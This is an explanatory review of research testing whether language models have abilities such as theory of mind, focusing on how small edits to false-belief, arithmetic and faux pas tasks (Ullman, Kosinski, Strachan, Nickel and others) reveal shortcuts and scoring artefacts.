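# Cognitive abilities claimed for language models and tested with altered tasks

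## How changing a task can test a claimed ability

Since 2022, researchers have credited language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with abilities that nobody set out to train into them, including following what another person believes, drawing analogies and working out causes. Much of the debate over these claims depends on experiments in which a researcher slightly changes a task the model does well and gives it again. In one such task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, correctly writes that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate. But when the story is changed so that the bag is transparent and Sam can see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still writes "chocolate".

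The ability being tested is theory of mind, the ability to track what others believe, want and know. The original story is a false-belief task, in which a character believes something the reader knows to be false, followed by a question about that belief or about what the character will do. Making the bag transparent turns the story into a true-belief control, a version changed as little as possible so that the character's belief is true. Ullman (2023) wrote this edit and several like it in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. GPT-3.5's wrong answer to the edited story casts doubt on its earlier right answer, because it may have been following the label both times and ignoring what Sam could see. How much doubt is justified depends on how these models work and on what else the edit changed.

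### Prompts and completions

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text, or token, comes next. A token can be a whole word or a fragment; a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Developers train the model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet, by having it predict each token from the ones before. They usually then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer.

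To test a model, a researcher writes the item into a prompt, the text the model receives, and looks at the completion, the text it produces. Some researchers read the completion, while others look at the probabilities behind it. Ullman, for example, ended the story with "She believes that the bag is full of" and compared the probabilities of "popcorn" and "chocolate". A prompt may also contain a few solved examples or a request to reason step by step. Small details of the prompt can affect the answer. Ullman found that a stray double space in the transparent-bag story changed GPT-3.5's answer to a related question, about which food Sam loves eating, from popcorn to chocolate.

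Developers later built reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. This training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Many of the best-known failures on altered tasks come from models without this training, so it matters which model a result is about.

### Two senses of "emergent"

Researchers often call these abilities emergent, in two different senses. In one sense, an ability is emergent if nobody trained the model for it. Michal Kosinski, whose work Ullman was answering, used the word this way when he proposed in 2023 that theory of mind may have "spontaneously emerged" in language models.

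In the other sense, which concerns model size, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. Their paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, includes a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) of short arithmetic problems. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on it until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), where scores rose sharply. Wei and colleagues connected the two senses by remarking that pre-training does not explicitly include the tasks on which such jumps occur.

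In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the scoring can produce the jump. Suppose that an answer has *L* digits and that a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the scorer gives credit only when every digit is right, the expected score is *p* to the power *L*. If *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 as models grow, the expected score on five-digit answers rises from about 0.03 to 0.59. An ability seems to appear suddenly, although the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 0.5. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures.

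Wei and colleagues anticipated this objection and thought it at best a partial explanation. Later work mostly supports their view. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on multiple-choice exams with continuous measures, such as the probability of the right option, and still found a tipping point once the models' prediction error in training fell below a certain level. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not others.

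None of this settles whether models have abilities that nobody trained into them. An untrained ability can grow smoothly, and a score can jump because of something other than the ability the test is named after. Altered tasks provide evidence almost entirely about whether an ability was untrained.

### Right answers from other sources

A high score can be misleading if the model's training data contained the test items or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. The model may then be recalling answers. Ananya notes in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* that OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included parts of BIG-Bench and of a reading test called DROP. Outsiders cannot check many models for contamination because the companies do not disclose the training data.

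A model can also do well on questions it has never seen by using a shortcut, which relies on surface features of the item instead of the ability being tested. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense from 2011, shows how easily a test can allow shortcuts. Its items are pairs of nearly identical sentences. In one pair, a tree falls in a storm and crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" removed in one sentence and repaired in the other. The test-taker must say what "it" is. The designers wanted this to require knowledge of trees and roofs, but people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, and a model that has learned this association can answer without using anything else in the sentence.

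Yanai Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving RoBERTa, a language model that had scored above 80% on the real sentences, nonsensical versions that no person could be expected to answer. RoBERTa got at least 60% right, as Ananya reports. The chance level, the score that blind guessing would earn, is 50% when there are two options, so the remaining words contained clues to the answers.

Psychologists met the same problem in the early twentieth century with Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic before German audiences. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to involuntary movements of the person asking. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or stood where he could not see them, though neither change made the sums harder. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) treats the case as a cornerstone of research on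 animal minds and compares it with image classifiers whose accuracy collapses on pictures altered too slightly for people to notice. Pfungst's work is a good model because it also identified what Hans *could* do, which was to read people remarkably well. A well-chosen alteration can reveal the cue a solver depends on, which is more useful than a lower score alone.

Failures on altered items deserve more weight than a simple average gives them. Ullman imagines a machine that gets a hundred products like 5 × 5 right and then completely fails on 213 × 261. Its average score is over 99%, but the sensible conclusion is that it has memorised a table. Real models have behaved somewhat like this. When Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-4 and two predecessors on multiplication, the models were perfect on one- and two-digit numbers but got hardly any four- and five-digit problems right, according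 to Ananya. However, longer multiplication has more steps where errors can occur, and many people who know the method would fail at 213 × 261 in their heads. An alteration is most informative when it separates the ability from the shortcut without making the task harder in other ways, which is difficult to arrange in practice.

### Four kinds of alteration

A task variant is an existing test item that a researcher has changed in a controlled way. The studies use four main kinds, and each can go wrong in a different way.

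**Rewording variants** change a problem's wording, names or numbers but keep the solution method. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) builds such variants from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. In one problem, Sophie's nephew has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 rings and a tube of bouncy balls, which makes 62 toys in total, and the solver must find how many balls were in the tube. *GSM-Symbolic* turns this problem into a template in which the name, the relative and all the quantities can vary. A solver that understands the problem should do about equally well on every version, while one that remembers the published solution should do worse on the new ones.

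Scores can also fall because the new numbers are larger and harder to calculate with, and a gap of a few points may be luck when there are only 100 original questions. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models and found that the variants did contain larger numbers on the whole, and that only 8 models showed a statistically significant change. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) kept the numbers and answers in high-school problems and changed only names, contexts and variables. Accuracy still fell, by 9 to 11% for the smaller of its 34 models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) altered the presentation of competition problems in 14 ways. The leading models largely kept their accuracy, while reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights lost up to 55% of theirs on average. Some models are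 therefore sensitive to wording, but a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

**Answer-changing edits** are small changes after which the same principle gives a different right answer, like making Sam's bag transparent. A solver that tracks what Sam can see will switch from chocolate to popcorn, while one that has only learned how such stories usually end will stay with chocolate. This kind of edit tells the two apart better than rewording does, because the shortcut leads to a particular wrong answer, so a model that relies on it should score below chance instead of doing only slightly worse.

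But the edit usually adds something new to understand. In Sam's case, the model has to recognize that transparent plastic makes the contents visible. Psychologists call this an auxiliary demand, something an item requires besides the ability it is meant to test. Ullman acknowledged this problem with another story, in which he moved a cat from *in* a basket to *on* it. He wrote that the wrong answers might reflect a failure to understand the scene or the spatial relation as well as a failure of theory of mind.

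**Counterfactual tasks** are familiar tasks done under an unfamiliar rule or convention. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, write a task as a function *f*<sub>w</sub>(*x*), where *x* is the input and *w* is the set of conditions under which the task takes place. An ordinary test changes only *x*, whereas a counterfactual task changes *w* and keeps the general procedure. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. Nine is written "10" in base 9, so 7 + 2 gives 0 with 1 to carry, and 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 gives nine again. A solver with a general grasp of addition should do about as well in either base, while one that has stored base-10 sums should do much worse in base 9, perhaps answering 89. Across 11 tasks, GPT-4 and three other models scored consistently lower under the unfamiliar conditions, though mostly above chance, which suggests that they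 relied partly on general procedures and partly on what they had stored for the usual conditions.

A model may fail a changed task because it never understood the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a simple question that tests whether the model has grasped the rule. For base 9, they asked which whole number follows a given one (20 follows 18). The changed task may also be harder, since base-9 sums have slightly more digits on average. People might do worse too if they had to hurry, so the old distinction between competence (what a system can do in principle) and performance (what it does on a given occasion) applies here.

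**Added irrelevant material** leaves the original problem intact. In an example from Mirzadeh and colleagues, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190. A solver that understands the situation will ignore the size of the fruit, while one that turns every number into an operation will subtract five. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted five and answered 185. Across a set of such problems, accuracy dropped by as much as 65 percentage points.

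But a reader may reasonably assume that a questioner who mentions five small kiwis means them to affect the answer. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this with 945 newly generated problems of the same type. An auditing model judged the added clause truly irrelevant in only 117 of them. On those 117, GPT-4o and two newer Claude models lost at most two points, a loss statistically indistinguishable from zero. Apple, where Mirzadeh and colleagues did their work, never released the original kiwi-style problems, so outsiders can't check how many of them would pass the same audit.

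## False-belief tests written for people and given to language models

The claim that language models had acquired theory of mind was at first based on two tests that developmental psychologists wrote for young children in the 1980s. Both are false-belief tasks. They use false beliefs because a child can predict what a character with a true belief will do just by reporting the facts, without thinking about the character's mind. Reporting the facts gives the wrong answer when the belief is false.

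### The bag and the basket

In the unexpected contents task, which Perner, Leekam and Wimmer published in 1987, a container holds something other than what its label indicates. The child knows what is inside and has to predict what somebody who has only seen the outside will think it contains. The story of Sam and the mislabeled popcorn is a version written for language models. The model has to distinguish what the bag contains, popcorn, from what Sam thinks it contains, chocolate.

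The unexpected transfer task, which Wimmer and Perner published in 1983, is better known as the Sally–Anne test. In it, someone moves an object while another person is out of the room. In one version for models, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school. While he is away, Mark takes the cat out of the basket, puts it in a box and goes to work. John comes back not knowing what happened, so he will look for the cat in the basket.

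### The February 2023 preprint

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave stories of both types to nine models. The classic stories were probably in recent models' training data, a problem Keller and Eisenmann also raise for GPT-4. So research assistants who did not know his hypothesis wrote 20 new stories of each type.

The model had to complete three unfinished sentences for each story, one about the facts and two about the belief. Sam's were about what she sees when she opens the bag, what she believes it is full of, and which food she loves eating, given that she is delighted to have found the bag. The third sentence tests the belief indirectly because the word "believes" might hint that the belief is wrong. The model then got a reversed version of the story, with chocolate in a bag labeled "popcorn". A task counted as solved only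 if all six completions were right, which has a 1 in 64 chance of happening by guessing between the two foods.

Models with up to 6.7 billion parameters solved almost none of the tasks. The first version of the largest GPT-3 model and Bloom, an openly available model of about the same size, solved about 30%. The January 2022 version of GPT-3, text-davinci-002, solved 70%. The November 2022 version, text-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 of the popcorn example, solved 93%, or all 20 transfer tasks and 17 of the 20 contents tasks. Ullman said the claim "would be a watershed moment" if it were true, in Discover Magazine's *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?*

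Kosinski first placed text-davinci-003 at the level of nine-year-old children. In March 2023 he added GPT-4, which solved about 95% of the tasks, and switched to a different set of data on children. Text-davinci-003 then matched seven-year-olds, so the exact age is not very informative. He also argued that the models took a harder version of the test, because they had no dolls or drawings to help them and had to complete a sentence, while children often only answer yes or no.

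In one check for shortcuts, he shuffled the words of a story at random 10,000 times but left the unfinished sentences intact. GPT-3.5 gave the right set of three answers 3% of the time for the popcorn story and 11% for the cat story, compared with 12.5% for random choice, so word counts alone don't produce the right answers. But this check could not have detected a shortcut that needs whole sentences, such as repeating the word on the label whenever the question is about a belief, because shuffling destroys those shortcuts too.

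In another, more telling check, Kosinski fed GPT-3.5 the two stories one sentence at a time and tracked the probabilities of its answers. He lengthened the cat story so that Mark first moves the cat while John is watching. The probability that John would look in the basket fell from 80% to 10% after that move, rose again when John put the cat back, and stayed high when Mark moved it in John's absence. In the popcorn story, the probability that Sam loves eating chocolate fell from about 80% to about zero once she had opened the bag, but the added sentence names popcorn, which may have been enough to cause the drop. The cat result is harder to dismiss because the added scene was in effect a true-belief control, and the model's answer changed with what John had seen.

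But it was only one story, and the scoring of the 40 tasks included no scene in which the character was right. A solver could therefore have earned a perfect score by assuming that the character is always wrong. False-belief stories prevent a child from passing by reporting what is true, but a test that uses only such stories allows this other shortcut.

### Adding stories in which the character is right

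Ullman's edited stories, including the one with the transparent bag, exploited this gap. A heavily revised version of Kosinski's preprint, *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), includes three true-belief controls for every false-belief story. PNAS published the final study in 2024 as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*.

In each control for the popcorn task, Sam ends up believing, correctly, that the bag contains popcorn. She looks into the bag before reading the misleading label (the open-container control), the label matches the contents (the correct-label control), or someone else tells her what is in the bag (the informed-protagonist control). A model that repeats the label gets the open-container and informed-protagonist controls wrong, and a model that always attributes a false belief to Sam gets all three wrong. The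 reversed versions, which swap chocolate and popcorn throughout, detect a model that merely prefers one of the words.

Each task had eight stories with two prompts each, and the model had to answer all 16 prompts correctly to pass the task. There were again 40 tasks, written by an assistant who did not know the hypothesis. Scores fell sharply.

| Model | Preprint, early 2023 | Revision, August 2023 | PNAS, 2024 |
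|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 93% | 35% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | about 95% (March 2023 model) | 90% (June 2023 model) | 75% (June 2023 model) |

The controls account for only part of the fall. Kosinski also corrected the stories after comments from reviewers. On the corrected false-belief stories and their reversals alone, text-davinci-003 dropped from about 90% to 60%, and adding the controls lowered its score to 20%. It handled the false belief correctly in 24 of the 40 tasks, but got at least one control prompt wrong in 16 of those 24. The wording evidently matters a good deal too. Between August 2023 and publication, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 each lost another 15 points, although the abstracts of both versions describe the same combination of stories and controls.

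Under the first version's rules, those 16 tasks would have counted as successes, just like the eight in which the model also recognized when the character was right. The 93% score on false-belief stories therefore did not measure how reliably text-davinci-003 kept track of what a character knew.

However, the 20% score probably makes the model look worse than it was. Scoring is all-or-nothing, as in the arithmetic example of Schaeffer and colleagues, and the controls raised the number of prompts a model must get right from 4 to 16. A model that gets each prompt right 88% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 60% of tasks with 4 prompts but only 13% of tasks with 16, even if it were equally accurate on true and false beliefs. The drop from 60% to 20% therefore doesn't show by itself that text-davinci-003 was attributing false beliefs in every scenario. Its error rate on each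 kind of control would be better evidence.

GPT-4's 75% is a strong result under these rules. If errors are independent, it corresponds to answering about 98% of the prompts correctly, and a model that attributed a false belief to everybody would have scored zero. The score is only loosely comparable with GPT-4's earlier 95% because OpenAI updated the model in between. *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* equates 75% with the performance of six-year-olds, but the children's figures come from false-belief stories. Research that Kosinski cites found that four- to six-year-olds also make errors on true-belief stories, so six-year-olds might score below 75% if they had to pass the controls as well.

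### What Kosinski concluded

Kosinski proposed from the beginning that theory of mind, or something like it, emerged as a by-product of training models on language. Human writing often describes people who hold different beliefs. To understand "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy", a reader has to separate Virginie's belief from Floriane's, and both from how Akasha really feels. A model that could do this would predict such text better, so training might produce the ability. He also cited evidence that language and theory of mind are linked in people, including the late development of theory of mind in those with little exposure to language. In a 2025 interview with PsyPost he went further, calling language models "in essence, models of the human mind".

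He is more careful in his papers. In the preprint, he urges caution and considers that the models may be exploiting unknown patterns in language, in which case, he argues, the tests may not measure theory of mind in people either. In the published abstract, he writes that a "ToM-like ability" "may have emerged", and he allows for other interpretations.

In the revised study, Kosinski also discusses John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who understands no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following instructions. Kosinski accepts that nobody in the room understands Chinese, but compares the person to a single neuron instead of a whole network. He then imagines replacing every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room that does exactly the same job. He thinks the resulting brain should get credit for understanding and theory of mind, although no single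 room has either, so theory of mind must appear somewhere between one room and the complete replica. He leaves readers to decide whether present language models have reached that point. The argument is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks a machine built from simple parts could never have theory of mind, but it gives no reason to think that GPT-4 has it.

There is another reason to doubt the word "spontaneously". *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), a review of this research, describes a comparison of 11 models with children aged 7 to 10, in which models tuned to follow instructions could outperform the children. The suggested explanation is that such tuning rewards cooperative communication. If so, the ability comes partly from how developers train a model after its basic training on text, even if they did not intend to teach it about beliefs.

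In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to PNAS, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) credit Kosinski with controlling for simple heuristics, but think the sudden jump in scores makes it likely that developers trained or engineered the newer models to solve these tasks. They have no direct evidence for this. Kosinski had argued that nothing indicated deliberate engineering, and outsiders cannot settle the matter without knowing what the training contained. Pang and colleagues predict that a model trained on false-belief tasks will attribute false beliefs too readily when a story merely resembles such a task. Kosinski's controls test for much the same error, and GPT-4 avoided it in at least three-quarters of the tasks. Pang and colleagues also want tasks with a radically different pattern, which Kosinski's do not provide, since all 40 follow the two classic plots with new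 names and objects.

### Faux pas, and two misleading scores

Other theory-of-mind tests do have different plots. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave five of them to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, a Meta model with publicly downloadable weights. Besides false belief, the tests covered hints, irony, faux pas and "strange stories" about things like misdirection. Each model took each test in 15 separate sessions. Of the study's 1,907 human participants, 250 took the main tests and the rest took the follow-ups.

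In the study by Strachan and colleagues, all the models and nearly all the people passed the false-belief test, including newly written stories. This adds less to Kosinski's result than it seems to. The study also used a true-belief control, in which the second character moves a different object instead. This detects a solver that names the last place mentioned, but a solver that always names the place where the first character left the object passes both versions. Kosinski's controls are the better test here. Strachan and colleagues also tried edits like Ullman's, on which the GPT models did poorly, though people failed half of them too.

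GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants on hints, irony and strange stories, while LLaMA2-70B scored lower. The order was reversed on the faux pas test. In one of its stories, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The question that counts is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. LLaMA2-70B outscored people, answering every such question correctly in 14 of its 15 sessions. GPT-4 scored well below people, and GPT-3.5 got almost nothing right.

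These scores do not necessarily show that the otherwise weakest model understood embarrassing remarks best. The GPT models correctly recognized that Jill would feel hurt, but when asked what Lisa knew, they usually answered that the story did not give enough information. Only two of 349 responses stated that the speaker did know.

GPT-4 might have given such an answer because it had not worked out what Lisa probably knew, because it had several explanations and could not rank them, or because it had the most likely explanation but would not commit to it. To distinguish these possibilities, Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered every question correctly. GPT-3.5 improved greatly but still failed to recognize the faux pas in about 9% of items.

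This did not settle the matter, because the right answer was the same in every story. A referee had raised that problem in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The referee asked GPT-4 whether someone in the story had said something wrong, without supplying any story, and it nearly always answered yes. Strachan and colleagues scored a different question, to which the answer was "no", but the same objection applies because a model that always attributes ignorance would appear to be an expert on faux pas.

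So they wrote six new stories, each in three variants. The remark suggested that the speaker did not know the awkward fact in one variant, that the speaker did know it in another, and neither in a neutral one. These are answer-changing edits in the sense used earlier. To check them, 900 people each judged a single item, and their answers shifted between the variants as intended. GPT-4's answers shifted in the same directions. It was unsure in 42 of 90 responses to the neutral stories, compared with 6 of 90 when the remark implied ignorance. People were unsure less often on the neutral stories, in 28 of 303 answers.

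LLaMA2-70B did not reliably distinguish the neutral stories from those in which the speaker seemed to know. It also reported that somebody had said something offensive in every story, including the innocent ones, whereas GPT-4 did so in 15% of neutral cases and people in 19%. The edited stories thus showed that LLaMA2-70B's near-perfect score came largely from a tendency to find a faux pas in any story, and that GPT-4's poor score came from declining to commit to an inference it could make. Strachan and colleagues call the LLaMA2 result "illusory", which is slightly too strong, since that model did attribute ignorance more often in the faux pas stories than in the neutral ones.

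It is also debatable whether GPT-4's original answers were mistakes. In an early draft, Strachan and colleagues illustrated the test with a story about an uncle and an apple pie. Another referee wrote in Nature Human Behaviour's review file that GPT-4 seemed right to call that story unclear. Only 78% of human participants had given the expected answer, one of the lowest rates for any item. The final paper instead uses the curtains story, for which 92% gave the expected answer. So on some items, the scoring penalized an answer that a sizeable minority of careful readers might give.

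Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 hedges because OpenAI trained it to avoid stating things it has no evidence for. The referee who had asked about the missing stories objected that understanding a hint also requires going beyond what the text states, and GPT-4 was better at hints than people were. Strachan and colleagues replied that a hint question leaves room for speculation, whereas the faux pas question requires a definite answer. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI could compare GPT-4 with a version that had not received this training.

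## Small edits that change what a character should believe

Ullman introduced answer-changing edits to the debate about theory of mind in February 2023, within weeks of Kosinski's preprint. He wrote four edited versions of each of Kosinski's two example stories, one about mislabeled popcorn and the other about a cat that is moved. He tested them on GPT-3.5 because he expected weaker models to fail wherever it did.

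### Eight edits of two stories

Ullman kept Kosinski's unfinished sentences. One tests directly what the character believes or thinks, and another tests it indirectly, through the food Sam loves eating or the place where John will look for the cat. On the original stories, GPT-3.5 gave the right ending a probability of 99% for Sam's belief, 82% for the food she loves, and 98% for each of the two sentences about John.

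Each edit should have turned the model away from those endings. The table shows how much probability GPT-3.5 still gave them.

| Edit | Old answer, now wrong | Direct question | Indirect question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam's bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A trusted friend has told Sam about the popcorn | chocolate | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% | 63% |
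| The cat's containers are transparent | the chest where John left it | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is *on* the basket, then *on* the box | basket | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | basket | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | basket | 99% | 54% |

Some of these stories require very little inference. In the third, before Sam enters the room, a friend tells her that the bag has popcorn in it and that she should ignore the label. Sam believes her friend. She then finds the bag, cannot see inside and reads the label, and GPT-3.5 completes her belief with "chocolate". Ullman concedes that one could invent a reason for this, such as Sam forgetting what her friend said, but he thinks it simpler to conclude that small changes cause the model to make mistakes. While trying out edits, he noticed that the label strongly affected the answer if the character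 read it at the end, and the fourth story is an extreme case of this.

GPT-3.5 continued to make errors in the cat stories when they included further hints. It still chose the glass chest when John looked carefully around the room, and it failed when the containers were opaque but the cat's tail stuck out of the box. It made similar mistakes when John himself phoned Mark and asked him to move the cat.

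The last edit barely changes the story. John and Mark return together, and the question is about Mark, who put the cat in the box. Ullman argued that Mark's belief is as easy to work out as John's. But a model that has merely learned from many Sally–Anne stories that people look where the object isn't might give the same answer for both men, as GPT-3.5 did.

The model did less badly on the indirect questions. Making the bag transparent lowered the model's probability that Sam loves chocolate from 82% to 36%, and asking about Mark instead of John lowered its probability of a search in the basket from 98% to 54%. So some of the edits did affect the model, at least when the question avoided the words "believes" and "thinks", which fits Kosinski's reason for asking indirectly.

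However, each number comes from a single prompt, and the stray double space was enough to change which food the model said Sam loves. An earlier version of the paper counted that answer as another failure, which Ullman then corrected. "Chocolate" led by 53% to 39% with the extra space, but "popcorn" led by 58% to 36% once it was removed. The space moved the probability of "chocolate" by 17 points, whereas making Sam unable to read moved it by 4 and the friend's warning by 1. The direct answers favor one option too strongly for a 17-point shift to explain them, but interpreting the indirect ones requires testing more stories.

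### The same edits on more stories

As part of a larger study of 15 models, Shapira and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, applied Ullman's edits to Kosinski's other stories wherever the plot allowed it. With the originals and some true-belief controls, this made 110 contents stories and 73 transfer stories. When the containers in the contents stories were transparent, GPT-3.5 Turbo (a later chat model) and GPT-4 each answered correctly 18.8% of the time. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, repeated this test with 14 stories and 20 answers to each. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 22% and GPT-4 scored 20%, so the low scores were not due to chance in a single run.

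Shapira and colleagues found that newer models sometimes did worse than older ones on the transfer stories. GPT-4 was right 97.5% of the time on the original stories but never when the containers were transparent or when the cat was *on* them. The older text-davinci-002 scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those two edits. Each edit had at most 20 stories, so the percentages are rough, but GPT-4's fall to zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

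GPT-4 did not simply name the first location every time. It was right 83.3% of the time when somebody had told the character about the move, and 68.8% of the time when the question was about the person who did the moving. Always naming the first location would have scored zero on both. GPT-4 changed its answer when the text stated that the character had been informed, but not when the character only had to look.

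The largest set of edits comes from *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind* (Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues, 2026), which has seven new scenarios of the two classic types and up to ten edited versions of each. Five kinds of edit come from Ullman and five are new. In an example of one new kind, Esther gets a gift box from her parents. She can tell by shaking it that it holds something small, like truffles or licorice. They wrote on the card that they were certain she would like the present, and she once told them that chocolate truffles are the only sweets she enjoys. She should therefore expect truffles, although the box actually contains licorice.

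Each version has 16 questions built on Kosinski's template, including his controls, for a total of 1,088. The main results use only the two questions per version that correspond to the false belief in the classic story. The table shows the average score of six models, first when they answered directly and then when a chain-of-thought prompt made them write down the character's belief after every sentence.

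| Edit | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| None (classic stories) | 67.2% | 89.6% |
| Question about another character | 71.5% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated details added | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| Object changes by itself, as fruit ripens | 55.7% | 43.6% |
| Character relies on what is usually inside | 50.8% | 51.9% |
| Character filled or labeled the container | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| Transparent container | 38.9% | 43.5% |
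| Character infers the contents from feelings, as Esther does | 37.6% | 25.5% |
| Known trickster gives misleading information | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| Character cannot understand the label | 35.4% | 27.1% |
| "On" instead of "in" | 32.9% | 24.2% |
| All stories, including the classic ones | 49.9% | 53.8% |

Nickel and colleagues tested six open-weight models (anyone can download them) from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna, Mixtral, Yi and DBRX. They left out GPT, Claude and Gemini, and they excluded reasoning models because they could not control the form of the reasoning. They did not test any people. The models were already old by February 2026, the date of the paper.

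When asked for direct answers, Vicuna and Yi scored slightly or considerably higher once the edited stories were included, although Nickel and colleagues report a steep drop for every model. Both had got most of the classic stories wrong, so Llama 3, which answered all 14 classic questions correctly, is a better test. It also got every question right when the edit only added unrelated details, but it got just 43% right with transparent containers, 25% with labels the character could not understand and 20% with "on" instead of "in".

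The step-by-step condition is more convincing because all six models did well on the classic stories and scored lower when the edited ones were added. Writing out the beliefs raised the average on classic stories by 22 points but the overall average by only 4. It helped a lot with the trickster edit but made several other edits harder.

Nickel and colleagues also found that models tended to answer correctly when their written steps were correct, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.58, and take this as a sign that the answers depend on the steps. But the steps counted as correct only if they ended in the right belief, which is nearly the same as the right answer, so some correlation was inevitable.

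These percentages come from small samples. No model answered more than 14 of the headline questions for any one edit, and Llama 3's 20% for "on" means 2 out of 10, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 52%. If all 16 types of question count, including those about the actual contents, the models score only 4 to 11 points lower on the whole set than on the classic stories. This smaller drop is weak evidence that the models can handle the edits, because the edits don't change the answers to many of the added questions.

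### Scores below chance

Random guessing cannot explain the lowest scores. Mixtral answered 13 of the 14 classic questions correctly but only 1 of the 14 about transparent containers. Coin tosses would produce a score that low less than once in a thousand attempts. Errors this consistent require a bias toward the wrong answer, which in these stories is the answer that would have been right before the edit.

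This reasoning assumes that the model chose one of the two options. Shapira and colleagues mention that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 sometimes replied "none of the above" or "both". These replies count as errors, so they can lower a score below 50% even if the model doesn't favour the stock answer. Ullman's results don't have this problem, because the model gave nearly all the probability to "chocolate" or "basket".

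The stock answer also doesn't explain every failure. In the gift box story, Esther still has a false belief, and the tempting mistake is to answer "licorice" because that is what the box contains. A low score there suggests that the models were reporting the facts, as very young children do, rather than attributing false beliefs too readily. Averaging that score with those from the transparent container stories mixes two opposite errors.

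### Objections to the stories

Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, point out that Ullman neither tried his eight edits on people nor extended them to a larger sample of items. The second point is more serious because Ullman mentions trying other cases but does not report how many GPT-3.5 got right, so the eight failures can't be read as a failure rate. He did not offer a systematic set because developers could train a model on it until it passed without learning anything general about minds. In a footnote, he apologizes to future researchers because his own paper may have the same effect. He also did not need a failure rate for his argument, since he holds that revealing failures outweigh a good average. Shapira and colleagues and Nickel and colleagues have since at least partly answered the complaint about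 sample size.

Neither study answered the complaint about people, who make mistakes on short written stories more often than one might expect. For their own false-belief test, Jones and colleagues used data from 1,156 online participants, who each read one story and then stated where the object was at the beginning and at the end. The researchers excluded the 513 who got at least one of these factual questions wrong. Many of them were probably not paying attention, but a model's score on an edited story means little without knowing what attentive people would score. When Strachan and colleagues gave edits of this kind to people, the participants failed half of them.

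A trial with people might also have exposed flaws in the wording. If Sam cannot read and cannot see into the bag, she has no reason to expect either chocolate or popcorn, so neither answer is right. In the phone-call story, Ullman kept Kosinski's sentence saying that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away, although Mark has just told him what was going to happen. A reader could reasonably take that sentence to mean that John still didn't know after the call. The version with transparent containers includes the same sentence.

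Some of the edits may no longer test theory of mind. Ma, Gao and Xu (2023), in *ToMChallenges*, argue that a valid test must require the solver to work out a mental state from physical events and to keep the other person's mental state apart from its own. They doubt that the transparent bag meets these criteria. A model must also know what a transparent bag reveals and guess whether Sam will believe what she sees or what the label says, and it could fail at either while still being able to reason about beliefs.

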